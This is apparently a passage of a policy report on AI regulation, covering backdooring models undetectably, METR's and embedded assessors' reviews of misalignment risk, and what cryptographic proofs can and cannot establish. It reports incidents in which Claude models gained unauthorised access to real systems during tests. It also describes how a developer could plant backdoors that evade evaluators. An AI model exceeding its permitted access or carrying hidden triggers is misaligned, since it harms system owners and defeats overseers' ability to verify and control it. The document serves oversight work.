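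With the second construction, a developer can deceive even an evaluator who has the weights and the training data. The developer uses an ordinary training method but replaces its random numbers with chosen ones that look random. This result covers only certain simple models, including those trained by the random Fourier features method. It assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind post-quantum cryptography is hard to solve.

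Neither construction is evidence that any commercial language model has a backdoor. The first is still a serious warning for a regulator whose evaluators can only send prompts, because a language model picks its next token much as a classifier picks a label. Random tests can estimate how often a model fails on typical inputs. Those inputs would almost never trigger a backdoor, so an accurate estimate could still miss what someone with the key could do.

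Proofs of inference don't help, because the backdoor is in the committed weights. If the evaluator approves such a model, the provider can prove that every answer came from it, including those the backdoor produces. To reduce the risk, the regulator should let evaluators examine the weights and ask who controlled the training run. It could also require the developer to train with random numbers from a public source and prove that it used them. That would block the second construction, which depends on the developer choosing the numbers.

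### What METR needed to judge risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows how much judgement a safety decision can require. Its argument about *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) relies on several claims. These include that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm unnoticed, and that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has discovered is very unlikely. Tests and training records support these claims, but people have to judge how strongly.

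METR reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities rather than the effectiveness of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

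The reviewers based this on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with the public report and a perfect set of proofs would not have learned this. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no wider access to the company, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

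METR had much more access for a second review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR saw sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two well-informed parties can therefore study the same evidence and still disagree about whether a company has reached its own limit.

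Anthropic removed a good deal from the published findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

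METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. The evaluators normally can't see customer data, legal advice or the models' architecture. They would need an exception to check FlashProve proofs, which reveal some of the architecture.

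OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
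| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |

Much of this work concerns evidence that a proof relies on but doesn't check. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A provider could prove its scores on those tests, but the proofs would be of little use if Transluce found the tests inadequate.

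Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters because, under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

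Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Both companies also agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. A regulator that relies on embedded assessors should have the power to set the scope of their work, protect the staff who talk to them, and continue the assessment if the company withdraws its consent.

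### Purpose, identity, harm and responsibility

Whether a use is lawful depends partly on who the user is and what they are trying to do. A toxicologist and a poisoner could ask the same question about a lethal dose and receive the same answer, with equally valid proofs, so an investigator could not distinguish them by the proofs alone.

| Question | Useful records | Whom to interview | Powers the regulator needs |
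|---|---|---|---|
| What was the user trying to do? | The whole conversation; files and orders connected with it | The user, colleagues | Access to private records with suitable legal safeguards |
| Who was the user? | Accounts, payments, company ownership | Sales staff, resellers | Mandatory identity checks for high-risk services |
| What harm followed? | Logs of the model's tool use; victims' own logs | Victims, independent specialists | Compulsory incident reports and preservation of records |
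| Who was responsible? | Contracts, internal messages, test results, release approvals | Engineers and managers | Orders for documents, testimony under oath, protection for whistleblowers |

A customer's name may not be enough to establish identity. According to Amodei's reply, Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies controlled from China, even if they buy through another country. To enforce such a rule, someone has to find out who owns the customer and whether it is buying for somebody else. A digital signature can link a request to an account, but it can't show who sent the request or who was paying that person.

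Investigators looking for harm may have to search a huge number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts it later discovered it had missed. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as serious. Zero-knowledge proofs could have confirmed which model wrote the commands in a given transcript, but they would not have uncovered the missed transcripts or shown the owners of the affected systems what the model did there.

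The same incidents raise the question of who was responsible. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Mowshowitz recounts the criticism that Anthropic, writing to Congress, blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals and later retreated from that position. To divide the blame between the company and its partner, a court would need their contract, the configuration records and evidence of who should have checked the connection.

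California's lawsuit against OpenAI also depends on evidence of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Proofs might help establish which models were involved. Testing the accusation about priorities requires internal messages, decisions and testimony.

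### Tying judgements to a particular model

Supporters of proofs can fairly reply that all these judgements are about a particular model, and that proofs can show whether that model is the one deployed.

A model's name is less reliable than a commitment for identifying which version a safety review covered. Mowshowitz explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 in METR's review. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. METR's main estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was for a different model, Model 4. To apply the review to Mythos 5.2, a reader has to work out how these versions are related. If each review listed the commitments of the models it covered, an inspector could compare them with the regulator's register, but she would still need expert advice on whether findings about one version apply to another.

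A commitment to the weights alone may also be too narrow. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The regulator might reasonably approve Fable for the public and Mythos only for vetted researchers. Proofs of the model's answers could not show which product was used, so each safety decision should also specify the filter, its limit and the permitted customers.

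A proof can narrow the dispute after an accident. Suppose a customer says a model gave him dangerous instructions, and the provider says someone else must have altered the text. If the provider signed the output and can prove that the approved model and filter produced it, investigators can stop looking for an intruder or an unapproved model. They can ask why the evaluator missed the problem, whether the regulator set the filter's limit too high, and what the provider knew when it released the model. If the provider can't prove how the output was produced, investigators should first check what the provider was actually running.
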